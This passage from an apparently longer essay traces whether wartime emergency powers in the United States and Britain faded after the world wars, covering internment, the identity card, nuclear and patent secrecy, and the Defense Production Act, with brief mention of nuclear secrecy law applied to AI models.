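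Other parts of the Espionage Act, which protect defense information, apply in peacetime and are still in force. Prosecutors have used them against people who gave secrets to the press, including Daniel Ellsberg in 1971 and Edward Snowden in 2013. The act also fits Tushnet's prediction that the measures officials wanted before an emergency will last longest. President Wilson asked Congress for new laws against disloyalty in December 1915, sixteen months before the United States entered the war, but Congress did not pass them until the country was at war.

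The government's campaign against radicals reached its height after the war, in the Red Scare of 1919 and 1920. Anarchists mailed or planted bombs in the spring of 1919, and one damaged the home of the attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer. Palmer set up a division to keep files on radicals and put J. Edgar Hoover in charge. In November 1919 and January 1920, federal agents and police arrested thousands of suspected radicals, many without warrants. The government eventually deported between five and six hundred people under immigration law, which Congress had tightened in October 1918 and which did not depend on a state of war.

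The Red Scare faded within months. Louis Post, a senior official at the Labor Department, canceled most of the deportation warrants he reviewed, and a federal judge condemned the government's methods. Attorney General Palmer wanted a peacetime sedition law. Congress had more than 70 versions before it at one point but passed none in 1920. In 1924 a new attorney general ordered the Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the FBI, to stop investigating people's political opinions.

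The Red Scare can be read as evidence that emergency powers decay. The bombs were real, and the repression subsided when the expected revolution did not come, so the government may have been responding to a new threat rather than clinging to old powers. But the war had already accustomed officials to treating dissent as disloyalty, and the deportation law they used dated from the war's final weeks. The episode shows how easily a government can redirect its efforts from a defeated enemy to a new one, though it does not show that repression lasts forever.

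### Scores on the four yardsticks

| Yardstick | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Money and people | Receded almost fully for the army, and mostly for the top tax rate | Receded for the armed forces, but spending stayed at about double its prewar share of national income |
| Legal authority | Mostly receded, but the Espionage Act and visa rules remained | Receded for industry, but not for foreigners, secrecy or public emergencies |
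| Organizations | Mostly receded, though the War Finance Corporation found new work | Mostly receded, with the ministries of Munitions, Food and Shipping all closed by 1921 |
| Actual use | Receded quickly for economic controls, but repression of radicals peaked after the war | Receded for most economic controls, but emergency powers found new uses in Ireland and in strikes |

The experience of running wartime agencies influenced policy after the agencies closed. Rockoff thinks that ideas about the proper role of government may have been the war's most important economic legacy in the United States. These ideas had little effect in the 1920s, but during the Great Depression the Roosevelt administration modeled its industrial policy partly on the War Industries Board and its farm policy partly on the Food Administration. This supports Higgs's view that crises change what people expect of government,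 although the wartime methods returned only after a second crisis.

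## The United States and Britain after World War II

Britain kept many of its economic controls well into the 1950s, while the United States again dismantled most of its wartime military within two years of victory. But between 1947 and 1950, Congress and President Truman created permanent security agencies and brought back the draft, and after June 1950 they more than doubled the armed forces.

### American demobilization

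The American armed forces grew from 334,473 people in 1939 to 12,209,238 in 1945, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Military Personnel (1939-1945)*. This time planners had prepared for peace. Soldiers earned points for length of service, combat, time overseas and parenthood, and those with enough would go home first. The army expected to keep 1.5 million ground and air troops.

Public pressure undid the plan, as the US Army Office of the Chief of Military History's *Peace Becomes Cold War, 1945-1950* recounts. The army released half of its eight million troops by the end of 1945. When it slowed the returns early in 1946, soldiers demonstrated in the Philippines, Germany, Hawaii and California, and over the next six months the army cut its remaining force by more than half. Truman also wanted a balanced budget, so he offered the military only the revenue left after all other spending.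 By June 30, 1947, the army had 990,000 volunteers, a third fewer than it had planned for, and the services together had 1,566,000 members.

The civilian controls ended almost as fast. The Office of Censorship stopped censoring the press on August 15, 1945, the day after Truman announced Japan's surrender. It closed that November, as did the War Production Board, which had decided what factories could make.

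Congress let price controls lapse in June 1946, prices jumped, and Congress restored a weaker version within a month. Ranchers then held back their cattle, and butchers ran out of meat. Truman lifted controls on meat prices in October and on nearly all other prices in November, a few days after his party lost both houses of Congress.

Rent control lasted longer. In 1948 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rent law passed after the fighting had stopped, on the grounds that the war had helped cause the housing shortage. Justice William Douglas warned that a war affects the economy for years, and that if Congress could use its war powers to treat every effect, they might swallow up all its other powers.

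The mass income tax also survived, along with the withholding system that collected it from wages. The economist Milton Friedman, who had helped design withholding at the Treasury, later wished the country could abolish it, though he still thought the war had made it necessary.

### Internment and the Korematsu ruling

In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army used this power to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The government held about 120,000 of them in camps, and roughly two-thirds were American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in Oakland, California, refused to leave, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three in December 1944.

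The policy was already ending by the time of the Korematsu ruling. On the same day, the Supreme Court decided in a separate case that the government could not detain a citizen whose loyalty it accepted. The army had announced a day earlier that most of the people it had removed could return from January 1945. The last of the ten main camps closed in March 1946.

The legal precedent lasted much longer. Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented, expected a military order to lapse with the emergency, but he worried more that a ruling approving it would leave the principle lying about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to pick up. In 1950 Congress passed a law allowing the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in a future emergency. The government prepared camps but never used them, and Congress repealed the law in 1971 after a campaign that Japanese Americans helped lead.

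A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 gave each surviving internee an apology and $20,000. In a 2018 ruling that upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Korematsu decision had been wrong from the start.

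Posner and Vermeule can fairly cite this history as support, since the government decided during the war to let most of the internees return, and the country later strengthened its protections against a repeat. But the government did not compensate the internees until 43 years after the war, and by then many had died.

### Britain's economic controls

Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, Britain's main wartime law, in a single day in August 1939. The Act let ministers make Defence Regulations. According to Hansard (1945), the official record of parliamentary debates, 687 of these were in force on May 8, 1945, the day of victory in Europe. Ministers revoked 179 the next day, including Regulation 18B, which they had used to detain people without trial. By October the total was 460.

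Most of the important economic controls were still in force. The wartime coalition had drafted a bill to keep them for two years after the 1939 act expired, but the Labour government that took office in July 1945 asked for five. Its home secretary, James Chuter Ede, admitted that Parliament had granted the powers for war and that ministers now wanted them for other purposes, such as fair prices and an even distribution of scarce goods, so he asked Parliament for new authority. The Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Act let ministers adapt existing regulations to these purposes but barred them from making new ones, except to control prices.

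Part of the argument for removing controls slowly was the experience of rapid decontrol after World War I. Ede told Parliament that his constituency had suffered badly from the inflation and slump that followed. Labour also believed in economic planning, whereas Lloyd George's government had never made a general case for its controls. There were also real shortages. In 1946 the government rationed bread, which it had avoided doing throughout the war, and it kept the ration for two years.

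The purposes of the 1945 act soon multiplied. When Britain ran short of dollars in 1947, the government asked Parliament to widen the act to deal with the crisis. "We are not at war; but we are facing grave economic difficulties," a Labour speaker said in the debate (Hansard, 1947). In 1951 another bill extended the act to defense because Britain was rearming during the Korean War. Gross describes the same spread from one emergency to another, although in this case ministers went back to Parliament for each extension.

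Harold Wilson, the minister for trade, began removing controls on a large scale in November 1948. He timed the announcement of this "bonfire of controls" for Guy Fawkes Night, when the British light bonfires, and staged a second the following March. Irving (2014), in *The Birth of a Politician*, calculates that the two bonfires ended the need for about a million licenses. One scheme had employed 131 people to issue 125,000 licenses a year for vacuum flasks and had met none of its aims. But the official who reviewed the controls for Wilson later conceded that the bonfires had consumed only the "dry wood". The government kept Defence Regulation 55, the legal basis for the whole licensing system.

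Britain ended clothes rationing in March 1949. Food rationing ended at midnight on July 3, 1954 (Bodleian Libraries, *On this day in 1954*, 2011), fourteen years after it began. Parliament put conscription on a peacetime footing from 1949 and lengthened service from eighteen months to two years in 1950. The last conscripts joined in 1960 and went home in 1963.

The Conservatives won the October 1951 election on a promise to "set the people free", and they inherited 215 Defence Regulations. By January 1959 only 38 remained, 25 of them minor or procedural, the lord chancellor told the House of Lords (Hansard 1959). These counts are a reasonable though imperfect measure of the wartime powers that remained. The total had fallen to about 31 percent of its VE Day level after six years, and to under 6 percent after almost fourteen.

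But the count is an imperfect measure, because it gives a rule that let people keep pigs and hens the same weight as Regulation 55, which allowed ministers to control any commodity. The lord chancellor himself warned that fewer regulations did not mean the government's powers had shrunk to match. Ministers had narrowed their use of the broadest regulations in 1955, but they could have widened it again without a new law. An opposition peer, Lord Silkin, added that Parliament had turned many of the former regulations into permanent law.

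In 1959 Parliament took away the power to widen the regulations and set most of what remained to expire at the end of 1964. In 1964 it made some of the surviving powers permanent, including price control for medical supplies.

One wartime act that survived was the *Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939*, which gave the government a general power to control trade. According to the official notes to the *Export Control Act 2002*, it was meant to be temporary, yet the emergency of 1939 remained its legal basis until 1990, when Parliament removed that condition. Parliament replaced the export power only in 2002, after an inquiry into arms sales to Iraq criticized the lack of parliamentary scrutiny, and the import power is still in force.

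### The identity card

Britain's wartime identity card shows how these pressures affected a single measure. The government had first tried a national register in 1915, to find out how many men were available to fight. Once ministers had the figure, they lost interest, and people mislaid their cards. Sylvanus Vivian, the civil servant who designed the second register, concluded that a card needed "parasitic vitality", meaning that people would keep it only if they needed it for something else. The historian Jon Agar explains in *Identity cards in Britain* that Vivian achieved this by tying the card to food rationing, so that nobody could renew a ration book without one.

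Parliament passed the National Registration Act in September 1939, and the government registered about forty million people, citing national service, national security and rationing as its purposes. The act had no expiry date and would end when the government formally declared that the emergency that had prompted it was over, so the officials who used the register also decided when to give it up.

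Eleven years later, 39 government agencies used the records. People showed their identity cards to collect parcels or withdraw savings at the post office, and the police routinely demanded to see them. London's police also used the cards to build an index of motorists' past offenses, until criticism made them stop.

On December 7, 1950, a policeman named Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, the manager of a dry-cleaning firm, while he was driving in north London and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused to show it. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment, and he appealed, arguing that the wartime emergency was over.

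Seven judges heard *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* in June 1951. They ruled against Willcock because the government had never made the declaration that would end the act, but they endorsed the magistrates' leniency. Lord Goddard, the lord chief justice, called it "wholly unreasonable" to demand an identity card from everyone the police stopped, and said Parliament had passed the act for security. Another judge, Patrick Devlin, warned against letting the public think the emergency had become a "statutory fiction". Hansard (1951) shows that within a week London's police had orders to ask for cards only when absolutely necessary.

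The judges had restricted the use of the power without ending it. In July the Marquess of Reading asked the House of Lords to call for the card's abolition. He pointed out that another emergency law from 1939 had an identical termination clause, and that the government had ended that law the previous October (Hansard, 1951). Ministers were treating the emergency as over only for the power they no longer wanted. The government replied that the card helped with conscription, rationing and the new National Health Service. Reading answered that the health service was permanent, so this argument would make the card permanent too.

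After the Willcock case, civil servants examined whether the register was worth its cost of £800,000 a year. Agar reports that they valued its measurable benefits at £522,000 to £722,000. The main argument for keeping it was that setting it up again in another war would cost £1 million. The new Conservative government abolished the card in February 1952 and expected to cut about 1,500 jobs and save about £500,000, according to Hansard (1952). The government kept the identity numbers for the health service.

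Food rationing, which had been the reason people kept carrying identity cards, continued for more than two years after the cards were abolished, so they cannot have been as essential to rationing as the government had claimed. The government had kept the cards after Germany's defeat. They were abolished after Willcock's refusal to show his made them controversial and an election brought in ministers less attached to them. Agar thinks it plausible that, without the refusal and the election, the health service would have replaced rationing as the reason to carry a card.

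### The American security state returns

In 1945 the United States closed security agencies as well as economic ones. Truman abolished the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence service, that October. Congress let the draft expire in March 1947. Then relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and the government began to rebuild its security apparatus.

The National Security Act of July 1947 created the National Security Council to advise the president, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a separate air force and a secretary of defense. In 1949, Congress strengthened the secretary's authority and created the Department of Defense. In June 1948, four months after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, Congress restored the draft for two years.

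Even so, the armed forces stayed small by later standards, as figures from the Army's historians and the Department of Defense show.

| Date | Military personnel |
|---|---|
| 1939 | 334,000 |
| 1945, wartime peak | 12,209,000 |
| June 1947 | 1,566,000 |
| 1948, postwar low | 1,399,000 |
| Mid-1950 | 1,454,000 |
| 1952, Korean War peak | 3,685,000 |
| 1960, low after Korea | 2,465,000 |

The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested an atomic bomb in 1949, but Defense Secretary Louis Johnson kept cutting military spending, even below Truman's tight limits. In April 1950 a government review recommended a large military expansion, but it was unclear whether Truman would fund it until North Korea invaded South Korea that June. The number of active-duty army combat divisions doubled from 10 to 20 within a year and a half, according to the Association of the United States Army's *U.S.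 Army Mobilization During the Korean War and Its Aftermath*. Congress also brought back economic controls through the Defense Production Act.

### A ratchet or a new threat

The timing of the military build-up favors the new-threat explanation, because the big increase in troops came only after an attack. If wartime institutions had held on to their power, the armed forces should not have been shrinking and short of equipment in the spring of 1950. Truman also badly wanted the power to require a year of military training for young men. He asked for it from late 1945, and Congress turned him down for five years.

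The ratchet thesis fits security organizations better. The US Army Office of the Chief of Military History describes the National Security Act of 1947 as a permanent replacement for the temporary arrangements that had coordinated the services during the war. Truman asked Congress to unify the services in December 1945, before he had settled on a policy of containing the Soviet Union. William Donovan, the head of the Office of Strategic Services, had proposed a permanent intelligence agency in 1944. When his plan leaked, newspapers likened it to the Gestapo, and Truman shelved it. Congress still created the CIA in 1947, but without police powers. This fits Tushnet's account, in which officials already want a power and a new danger weakens the opposition to it.

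At their postwar low in 1948, the U.S. armed forces were still more than four times as large as in 1939. That alone is weak evidence of a ratchet, because about half the army was overseas, mostly occupying Germany and Japan. The war had created these duties, and they would have required troops even if nobody in Washington had wanted a larger military.

World War II may also have changed what Americans regarded as a threat. After World War I, the United States had sent its army home while communists consolidated their rule in Russia. By 1947 it was prepared to defend Greece and Turkey. Higgs would attribute this change to a wartime shift in ideology. But bombers and atomic weapons had also made the oceans a weaker defense, the kind of technological change that Posner and Vermeule emphasize. The American evidence can't separate the two explanations, because the war both changed opinion and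 accelerated the technology.

The new-threat explanation fits the size of the forces better than the ratchet thesis does, but the war explains much of the new agencies' design. The wartime tax system also made rearmament easier to fund, because the government could raise existing taxes instead of creating new ones.

After the Korean armistice of July 1953, the United States demobilized much less than it had after World War II. The armed forces shrank by about a third from their peak, but at their low in 1960 they still had over a million more people than at their low in 1948. Congress kept renewing the draft until 1973. The Korean War had prompted the build-up, but the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued after the war and gave officials a reason to keep the larger forces.

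## Nuclear and invention secrecy since the 1940s

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in August 1946, while the army was still sending soldiers home, so the Cold War explains that secrecy less well than it explains the large army the United States kept after 1953. Congress made patent secrecy permanent in 1951, although officials had lifted almost all the wartime restrictions six years earlier. Both laws are still in force.

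### From the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear secrecy began among scientists. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany, urged colleagues in the United States and abroad to stop publishing research on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use it. By the middle of 1940 American physicists were voluntarily withholding papers. The Manhattan Project, the army program that built the atomic bomb, added censorship, background checks and a rule that workers should know only what their own jobs required. In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein calls secrecy on this scale "very nearly unprecedented".

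After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The main bill, by Senator Brien McMahon, at first had a section on the "dissemination" of information and would have left basic science unrestricted. In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. Congress then rewrote the section and retitled it "control of information". President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August.

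The act created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret", though the act does not use the phrase. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule would cover a discovery that a university student made alone.

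Officials have rarely applied the rule to private research. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reported at least two cases in which the government classified privately developed information under the act. Both involved using lasers to enrich uranium.

Congress loosened the system in 1954, mainly because it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Companies could get access to Restricted Data, and the commission could declassify information if doing so posed no "undue risk" to national defense. The old test had ruled out any adverse effect. But Congress also explicitly added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data. The 1954 act banned sharing Restricted Data with other countries, with some exceptions, until an international arrangement had set up enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. The nuclear-armed states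 have never agreed to such safeguards on their own arsenals.

### The Progressive case and the openness of the 1990s

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against a magazine, *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb and written an article about it for the magazine. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the design. The Department of Energy, which by then ran the weapons program, asked a federal court to stop publication. The department accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that putting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous.

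The judge granted a preliminary injunction in March, with some misgivings. That September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. As a result, no higher court ruled on whether the government may suppress information that a private citizen has assembled from public sources. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, but the government kept the legal power it had used to block it.

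After the Cold War, the Department of Energy pushed for more openness. In December 1993 its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, revealed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. She also released figures on plutonium production and information about government scientists' radiation experiments on people. The department made these disclosures under its existing power to declassify, and the born-secret rule did not change.

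The drive slowed within a few years. In 1998 Congress, worried that agencies were accidentally releasing weapons information when they opened old files, ordered them to check for it first. The next year, after allegations that China had stolen nuclear secrets, Congress extended the checks to files that agencies had already declassified. In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book, Rindzevičiūtė concludes from the book that the end of the Cold War was not a particular break in the history of nuclear secrecy. That seems right for legal authority, but it understates how much officials changed their use of that authority in the 1990s, when they published a great deal that they could have kept secret.

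### Secret patents in two World Wars

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. In wartime, publication is a problem because the enemy can read it too. In October 1917, Congress allowed the commissioner of patents to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent until the end of the war. Congress revived the power on July 1, 1940, seventeen months before Pearl Harbor. In 1941 it added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and in 1942 it extended the law for as long as the country was at war.

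The economist Daniel Gross used archives to reconstruct the World War II patent secrecy program in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). Patent examiners referred any application that seemed to bear on national defense to staff from four war agencies for review. If one agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office sent the inventor a secrecy order, which banned disclosure and suspended the application. Lifting an order required all four agencies to agree, which took two to six months. An official involved in the program wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place.

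The agencies imposed about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share reached one in three or four.

The government lifted most of its wartime secrecy orders on inventions within months. On August 30, 1945, before Japan had formally surrendered, a new patent commissioner met with the agencies to discuss how to remove the orders faster. The agencies had 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret. On November 30 a General Rescinding Order lifted all the other orders, 6,575 according to the encyclopedia entry *Invention Secrecy Act*. Reviewers had already released many other inventions individually. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

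During the war, a secrecy order stayed in force until four agencies agreed to remove it, but under the 90-day deadline it lapsed unless an agency asked for an exception. British ministers had given up economic controls after World War I in much the same way, by letting them expire. Some officials at the August meeting also doubted that secrecy belonged in peacetime, because it might delay technical progress and discourage inventors from applying for patents.

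But Congress had not repealed the wartime law and the United States was still legally at war, so the agencies could issue new orders without anyone's approval. By the summer of 1951 there were 3,435 in force, more than four times as many as at the end of 1945.

### How Congress made patent secrecy permanent

Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the authority for these orders. Congress responded with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, its first permanent law on secret patents. The House Committee on Government Operations found in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that Congress had considered the matter in 1950, before the Korean War, without resolving it. After Truman declared a national emergency that December, Congress was ready to grant what the Defense Department had repeatedly requested.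 Tushnet's account predicts this sequence.

The act limits a secrecy order to one year, and an agency can renew it only if it decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. But Congress suspended this limit during wars and declared emergencies, and orders in force during an emergency would last until six months after it ended. Truman's emergency stayed in legal effect until 1978, a quarter of a century after the Korean armistice, so agencies did not have to reconsider any order until March 1979. The House committee concluded that Congress had never set out a reason for keeping inventions secret in peacetime.

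The basic procedure has changed little since 1951:

1. An inventor files a patent application, and a small group at the Patent Office compares it with a list of sensitive technologies.
2. If the application matches, the group refers it to the defense agencies that might have an interest.
3. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order.
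4. The inventor may not disclose the invention without permission, and the Patent Office withholds the patent. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights, pay a fine or go to prison.
5. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it as often as it likes.

The list of sensitive technologies is classified. Nestor describes a 1971 version, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained, that included solar generators and inflatable boats. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year and puts about 50 under secrecy, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

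A secrecy order can range from an export ban to full classification. Inventors can petition for release, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to the defense agency for a decision. An inventor who loses can appeal to the secretary of commerce, possibly without knowing why the agency wanted the order. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates about five petitions for release a year, against more than 6,000 orders. A House committee reported in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

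### Compensation

Under the 1917 and 1940 laws, an inventor could claim compensation only if the government used the invention. The 1951 act also allows claims for damage that the secrecy order itself causes, once the patent office finds the invention patentable. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

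Inventors rarely get much compensation for secrecy orders. They filed 29 claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders that its patent board had requested. Ten were denied. The department argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government did not buy. The House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". In 2015 two inventors who had sued the Air Force over a secrecy order settled for $63,000, according to documents listed in FAS's *Invention Secrecy*.

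### How many orders are in force

The latest official figures, in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year and rescinded 40. The table lists this total with earlier counts from the House committee, Daniel Gross, Aftergood's *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy* (2006), and FAS (2018).

| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
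|---|---|
| End of 1945 | Fewer than 800 |
| Mid-1951 | 3,435 |
| End of 1958 | 6,149 |
| 1959–1978 | 4,100 to 5,100 |
| 1993 | 5,909 |
| 2005 | 4,915 |
| 2018 | 5,792 |
| 2024 | 6,471 |

The number of invention secrecy orders in effect fell by about a sixth between 1993 and 2005, but by 2024 it had passed the 1958 figure. It has since risen to 6,543, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. The web article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since, reports 102 new orders and 30 rescissions in fiscal 2025, which matches the change in the total. The 2024 jump in new orders did not continue.

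The total number of secrecy orders in effect reflects accumulation more than frequent use. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office imposed an order on about one application in 5,000, compared with one in 25 during World War II. But orders are lifted very slowly, and from 2020 to 2024 agencies imposed 674 and rescinded 81. Annual review does little to reduce the total when the agency that wanted the order also carries out the review.

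Most secrecy orders also go to government employees and contractors, whose work may already be classified. For them, an order mostly adds a patent rule to restrictions they had already accepted. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders, and none in 2024. Because private inventors never agreed to work in secret, the orders they receive are a better test of emergency power, and by this measure the government uses its power sparingly.

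### What secrecy did to later invention

Daniel Gross also measured the harm caused by the wartime orders. He identified 8,475 of the patent applications that the government ordered secret, about three-quarters of the total, and linked them to data on patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents, which had stayed secret after 1945.

Reviewers deliberately chose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year. To study companies, Gross therefore compared only patent holders that had received at least one secrecy order and had held patents before 1940. He asked whether those with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy behaved differently after the war.

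Companies more heavily affected by secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the fields where they had received them, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small companies and those without wartime research contracts. Contractors at least had the government as a customer, while other companies could neither patent a secret invention nor sell it openly.

A company that filed fewer patents may have kept its discoveries as trade secrets rather than stopped inventing. Gross thinks research itself fell, because large companies should have found it easier to switch to trade secrecy, yet they reacted less than smaller ones. The return of peacetime secrecy in the early 1950s may also have kept some companies away, so the wartime orders may not explain all of the lasting effect.

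Secrecy also hurt other inventors. Later patents cited a patent less if it had been secret for a long time, and Gross attributes this to a loss of follow-up inventions. The commercial effect was shorter. Gross searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the chemical company, for new terms that had first appeared in the titles of secret or open patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

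The orders also largely kept the inventions secret, as the government wanted. New technical terms from secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in books until after the war. This secrecy matters in judging the program because patent data do not measure the benefit of denying radar or cryptography to Germany.

### Why secrecy lasts

When Britain rationed steel or fixed the price of cloth, manufacturers knew what the controls cost them and lobbied for their removal. Much of the loss from invention secrecy is hidden. An inventor under a secrecy order knows about the loss but may not describe the invention in public, and companies that would have bought it or improved on it don't know it exists. The House committee found that even the patent office and the defense agencies' patent board kept no record of the compensation paid for secrecy orders.

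The officials who hold a secret also decide when to release it. They have reason to wait, because they may be blamed for releasing something dangerous, while hardly anyone notices if they withhold something harmless. Sometimes a secrecy order outlasts the reason for it. In 1963 the government put one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly to avoid paying about $650,000 to destroy the scrap, but the order stayed in force until February 1975.

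Release is also hard to undo. A government cannot recover a weapon design once a foreign laboratory has learned it, whereas it can bring back rationing that it ended too soon, as Britain did with some foods in 1919. Officials therefore have a reason to wait that isn't just selfish. Nuclear law also limits their ability to reverse some decisions. Some information about the military use of nuclear weapons has moved from Restricted Data to a separate category, which is still classified, and officials cannot move it back unless Congress amends the act, according to FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*.

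Together these incentives provide the kind of mechanism that Posner and Vermeule said the ratchet thesis lacked, though only for secrecy. The mechanism can fail, as it did in the mass release of 1945, but that release required a deadline that applied to thousands of orders at once and agencies that mostly wanted to end the secrecy.

### The danger that remained

Defenders of nuclear secrecy can reply that the emergency behind it never ended. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, other countries followed, and a workable weapon design is as useful to a new nuclear state today as it was in 1950. D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with Wellerstein, describes the reasoning behind Restricted Data as the belief that a threat to humanity's existence needs its own legal rules. On this view, the weapon itself made the law necessary, even though the war prompted it.

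This is a good argument for keeping weapon designs secret. It is a much weaker argument for keeping radar tiles secret, or for a rule that makes a private person's ideas secret before any official has examined them. It cannot justify secrecy that protects officials from embarrassment. The legal scholar Sudha Setty, whose review appears in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, notes that governments have used nuclear secrecy to hide inefficiency and failures at sites that caused serious harm to people and the environment.

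Several proposals would extend these laws to new fields. In 2012 the patent office asked whether it should also withhold patents to protect the country's "economic security". Companies objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system. In 2025 the office still gave national security as the only ground for a secrecy order.

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to an AI model that can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, the weights might count as Restricted Data, and nobody could take them back. They want the government to tell developers at what point the act applies to a model. They also question whether restricting information is the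 right tool once ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. The act covers only nuclear information, so making AI research in general secret from the moment it is created would require a new law.

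## Standing economic powers: production orders, declared emergencies and export controls

Secrecy lasts partly because its harms are hidden, but some economic powers have survived even though presidents use them in public and Congress votes on them repeatedly. The Defense Production Act lets the US government direct private industry. A president who formally declares a national emergency can use powers already written into other laws. Export controls require companies to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Each power dates from a war, and Congress at first either gave it an end date or limited it to wartime.

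### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. The act drew on the war powers laws of World War II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, by the historian Bell, describes the broad powers it gave President Truman to put military orders ahead of civilian ones, allocate materials, requisition equipment, expand factories, and control wages and prices.

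Congress let four of the act's seven titles expire in 1953, as the Korean War ended, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those titles had given the government the powers ordinary Americans were most likely to notice: to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer and real estate loans.

Three titles of the Defense Production Act are still in force. Title I lets the government attach a priority rating to an order. The company must accept the order, fill it before unrated orders, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders in an ordinary year, mostly for routine purchases. Title III lets the government offer loans, grants and guaranteed purchases to companies that expand production. Title VII contains several other powers, including those to demand information from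 businesses and block certain corporate deals.

Most of the Defense Production Act has always had a sunset clause. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), or about once every 17 months. Four sections never expire, including one that forbids the president to use the act to control wages or prices unless Congress agrees first.

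### How "national defense" widened

The president may use the act for "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly redefined. In 1950 it covered mainly military and atomic energy programs. Congress added energy supplies in general in 1980, disaster preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. A bill now before the Senate would add housing. The legal scholar Farber points out that the law even covers renewable energy (*Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, 2026).

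Presidents have used this latitude to speed up vaccine contracts and deliveries of baby formula, and President Biden invoked the act to get information from AI developers. Biden also used Title III to support clean energy, which some members of Congress opposed. President Trump has since used it for fossil fuels. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The same month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money was also going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

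Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would object to much of this spending under any law, but his description fits the recent record, though not every use of the act. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to rebuild weapons stocks after a war with Iran (*Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, The National, 2026), which is close to what Congress intended in 1950.

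Funding for the act has also grown. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Defense Department's budget request for fiscal 2027 alone included about $30.4 billion for it.

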